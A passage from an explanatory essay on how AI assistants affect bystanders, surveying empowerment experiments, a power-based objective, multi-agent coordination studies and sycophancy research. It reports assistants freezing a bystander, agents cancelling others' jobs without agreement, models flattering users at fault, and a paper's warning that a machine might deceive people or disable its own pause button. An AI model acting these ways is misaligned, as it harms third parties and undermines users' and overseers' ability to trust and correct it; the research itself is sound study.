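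The researchers can calculate Bob's empowerment without knowing what he wants. But he can lose empowerment without being worse off, such as when a box blocks a corner he would never have visited.

To isolate the assistant's effect, they add up Bob's empowerment over a whole episode, counting later steps slightly less. They then compare the total with what he would have had beside an assistant that moved at random:

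$$D_B = J_B(\text{random assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered him.

They also prove a condition under which this must happen. Call an action a trade-off if it increases the user's empowerment and costs the bystander at least $\delta$, including later effects. Suppose the trained assistant makes $\eta$ more trade-offs than the random one, and everything else it does differently gives the bystander back at most $\epsilon$. He then loses overall if

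$$\eta\,\delta > \epsilon$$

Ten extra trade-offs that each reduce Bob's utility by 0.2, for example, leave him worse off unless the assistant's other actions could raise it by at least 2. This is mostly arithmetic, but it shows that the harm depends on what the assistant does, so even many opportunities to block Bob do him no harm if the assistant doesn't take them.

The experiments used simulated five-by-five grids. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, score a point and get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes that block the way. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to help the user reach her current goal. They used 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

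| What the assistant can do | Aim: more empowerment for the user | Aim: the user reaches her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the assistant's aim can matter. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-seeking assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes him to remove it. An assistant that increases empowerment already assumes he will move at random, so it has less to gain by stopping him. Among assistants that increased the user's empowerment, the more capable ones, which could move any box, harmed the bystander less often than those that had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user.

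Some of the harm was simple obstruction. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never freed him because the user's goal never appeared there. The measure compares the assistant with one that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so it counts failing to free the bystander as disempowerment, just as it would count trapping him. Compared with an assistant that stood still, he would have lost nothing.

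The percentages also measure the share of layouts in which the bystander lost freedom, not how much he lost. The program that generated the layouts put some boxes around the user and kept the other boxes off the bystander's path, which may have given the bystander more freedom to lose.

### Putting Bob into the objective

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to fetch a key before they could score. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52 percent of these, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. Across all 106, the bystander scored significantly more points and the user scored significantly fewer.

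Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight but say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The more general objective is

$$J_U + \lambda J_B$$

and $\lambda$ works much like the user's caring factor, applied to empowerment instead of well-being. A loyal assistant would set it to whatever Alice feels for Bob, while a designer who thought she owed him more could fix a minimum. The experiment shows that a weight of 1 is costly for the user, but not whether a smaller weight could protect the bystander more cheaply.

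Another weakness of a simple sum is that a large gain for one person can outweigh another losing everything. If Bob falls from 1 bit to zero while Alice rises from 3 bits to 4.5, the total goes up.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that resists such trades. It covers everyone the machine affects and has no special place for a user. They first define the power of each person $h$ as

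$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $V_h(g)$ is the probability that the person would achieve a possible goal $g$ if they pursued it, given their knowledge, their mistakes and how others behave. The machine takes a wide range of goals into account without estimating which one the person has. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 gives reliable options more relative weight. When $\zeta = 2$, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while a person with four possible goals that would each succeed half the time has 0 bits.

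The machine then combines everyone's power:

$$U = -\Bigl(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Bigr)^{\eta}$$

With $\xi = 1$, each person adds one divided by their effective number of options, and the machine tries to keep the total small. The exponent $\eta$, a little above 1, discourages the machine from trading people's power now against their power later.

Suppose Alice has eight certain options and Bob has two. The reciprocals of these numbers add up to 1/8 + 1/2, or 0.625. Giving Bob one more option reduces the total to about 0.46. Giving Alice unlimited options could never bring it below 0.5, so the machine would help Bob rather than Alice.

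Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last choice. If the machine takes away one of Bob's two options, his part of the total, which the machine tries to keep low, rises from 1/2 to 1. If Alice already has at least two options, no gain for her can make up for this, but gains for two people can. If Alice, Bob and Carol each have two options, the total is 1.5. Leaving Bob with one option and giving Alice and Carol five each lowers it to 1.4, so the machine would do it. Like the sum of utilities, the formula allows gains for enough other people to outweigh one person's loss.

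It also doesn't exclude immoral goals. If "Bob is locked in his office" is one of Alice's possible goals, being able to lock him in increases her power, although Bob's power falls if she might do it.

Heitzig and Potham expect such a machine to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and to follow social norms, since people who rely on a norm lose power when others break it. They also warn that the machine might give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would leave them less able to achieve their goals, and that it might disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful. To discourage the deception, they suggest penalising the gap between what people expect each other to do and what they actually do.

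The paper's only simulation involved a robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. Because there was only one human, the robot never had to trade one person's interests off against another's, so the simulation didn't test the part of the formula meant to protect Bob.

### When everyone has an assistant

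Bob might do better if he had his own assistant than if Alice's assistant included him in its objective. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared how groups fared when each person had a separate AI agent and when a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. They used 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for something scarce.

In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers had a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text used to measure AI use, but their 92 jobs needed 288 million. Each researcher told their own agent which jobs mattered and why. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result.

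With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other reached 30 percent of the optimum, coordinators reached 64 percent, and teams whose agents couldn't communicate reached 7 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12, 32 and 2 percent. The gap was smaller in two other tasks.

| Task | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
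| Sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging software changes before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

It would be easy to blame selfishness, with each agent grabbing what it could for its own user. Some agents did behave like this. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Yet runs with such interference usually scored *higher* than runs of the same scenario without it. A machine that added up everyone's utilities might have cancelled some of those jobs too. The owners of the cancelled jobs could still complain that nobody had asked them. (Another AI model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers did not check its judgements against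 human ones.)

Passivity seems to have been a larger problem. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent, and agents that never submitted a job helped neither their own users nor anyone else. Larger teams also used more of the budget on work they didn't finish.

The researchers then added a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, though the largest teams didn't. In the software task, telling Opus 5's agents the order of priority was enough, without a leader. People could therefore keep their own assistants and still avoid much of the loss, if somebody had the authority to set priorities.

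The clinic task involves a bystander more directly. Every appointment is taken, so an urgent patient can be seen in time only if a routine patient moves. A run succeeded for an urgent patient only if that patient got a slot by the deadline and the routine patient who moved got a new one. When Opus 5's agents missed the deadline, they had often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This accounted for 75 percent of missed patients when each caller gave all the facts at once, and 57 percent when the facts were spread over several calls. An assistant can therefore fail its user by being too reluctant to disturb a bystander, even when it could make up for the disturbance.

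Clearer instructions solved most of this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rates rose to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' original scores.

In the fourth task, assistants arranged shared meals, restaurant tables and trips. One person in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Assistants nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without reading it. A software check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them without the check fixed 46 percent. In more than half of the Claude teams'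 runs, assistants also made unsupported claims about people.

Groups can do badly even when nobody's interests require it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two servers, each trying to get its own job done. In one test, nine jobs were left, and one server could process six and the other two. After learning that the larger server was working again, all nine agents, running Claude Haiku 5.5, chose it in all 24 runs, so six jobs finished and the smaller server's two places went unused.

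Any one of those agents would have served its own user better by choosing the other server, where it would have been certain to finish instead of having a two-in-three chance. The remaining eight would also have had better odds. The agents all had the same information and reacted in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents in a group different numbers without saying what they were for, and this was enough to spread the work with two of the five models they tested.

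One person's assistant can also benefit other people. In the negotiations studied in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), total gains were largest when people let an AI bargain for them. But only 19 percent preferred this, while 44 percent preferred an AI that gave advice. A participant who refused to delegate gained less herself and made worse offers to everyone else.

### Advice about a quarrel

An assistant that advises Alice can indirectly affect Bob by changing what she thinks she owes him. Suppose she has excluded him from a party and asks the assistant whether she was wrong. If it tells her she was right, he may never get an apology.

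In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI models are sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users or agree with them excessively, and how this affects people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of what the poster had done in 51 percent of cases.

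Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in such a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that took either their side or the other person's. Afterwards, all participants rated how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

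Approval reduced this willingness by about 28 and 21 percent in the imagined quarrels and by 10 percent in the real ones, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. It also made people more certain that they were right. Some participants wrote a letter to the other person. Of these, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50 percent after approval.

The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. A duty of care towards people outside the conversation, like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, would at least require a chatbot to mention Bob.

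Companies have little commercial reason to correct this. Participants rated the approving replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Alice, as the customer, rates the chatbot without any input from Bob, who needs the apology.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval, so some of the difference could come from critical chatbots encouraging people to apologise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with one they had edited to remove approval. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.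 This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured willingness to make amends, but it suggests that flattery may not turn people against each other as readily as Cheng and colleagues' results alone might imply.

Ibrahim, Hafner and their co-authors also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people as before. The chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, which seems to partly explain their lower satisfaction. They may have thought less of their friends by comparison, even though the friends had done nothing wrong.

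Warning users that a chatbot may side with them even when they're wrong doesn't seem to help the other person much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot a little less, but it didn't measurably increase their willingness to make amends, and any benefit was probably smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation.

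In all these studies, the researchers questioned only the chatbot's users and didn't follow up with the people those users had quarreled with. Nobody knows how many of those people missed out on an apology, or whether they wanted one.

### A user who loves or envies the bystander

None of these experiments tests whether a machine acts well for a user when it knows that the user loves or envies the bystander. Yang and colleagues' simulated users care only about reaching their own goals. The people who discussed real quarrels must have had feelings about the other person, but the chatbots had instructions to take a side whatever those feelings were.

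Suppose that blocking a corridor in one of the grids brings the user three more points and costs the bystander four. A selfish user gains 3. A user with a caring factor of 0.5 gains 3 − 2 = 1, so she would still want the corridor blocked, but one with a caring factor of 0.8 loses 0.2. A user with no caring and an envy factor of 0.5 gains 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5. An assistant trained only to increase the user's own points would block the corridor for all of them. This would hurt both the bystander and the user with a caring factor of 0.8, and it would give the envious user what she wanted even though the assistant had never learned about her envy.

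The closest case in *Worse Together* is a traveller who asks to pay more than an even share of a booking so that her companions pay less. Her assistant had to relay this request, and the teams often failed at that kind of task. But she had stated what she wanted, so the agents didn't have to infer how much she cared about the others or when her generosity would end.

Abels and colleagues came closer to testing an AI that serves one person when they told language models how much to value a partner's payoff. Developers could use similar instructions to make an agent represent a particular person. Estimates of how much the models valued the partner's payoff in one game helped predict their choices in the other two, so this concern carried over to some extent. But the study had no human user whose feelings the models had to work out.

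In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) assume that each agent weighs its own welfare against that of others, and they estimate both the weight and what the agent wants for itself. They do this by observing agents in different groups. If Alice takes the same route to work whoever is around, the route probably suits her, but if she takes it only when it keeps her out of Bob's way, she may be doing it for him.

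Once a machine has separated what a person wants for herself from how much she cares about others, it can act with any level of altruism. It could learn from a spiteful Alice how she likes to get to work, then set her spite to zero and plan a route that ignores the chance to get in Bob's way. This would apply Harsanyi's filter to an assistant's actions. But if the machine used a single weight for other people's welfare, it still couldn't tell an Alice who is both kind and envious from one who is only mildly kind.
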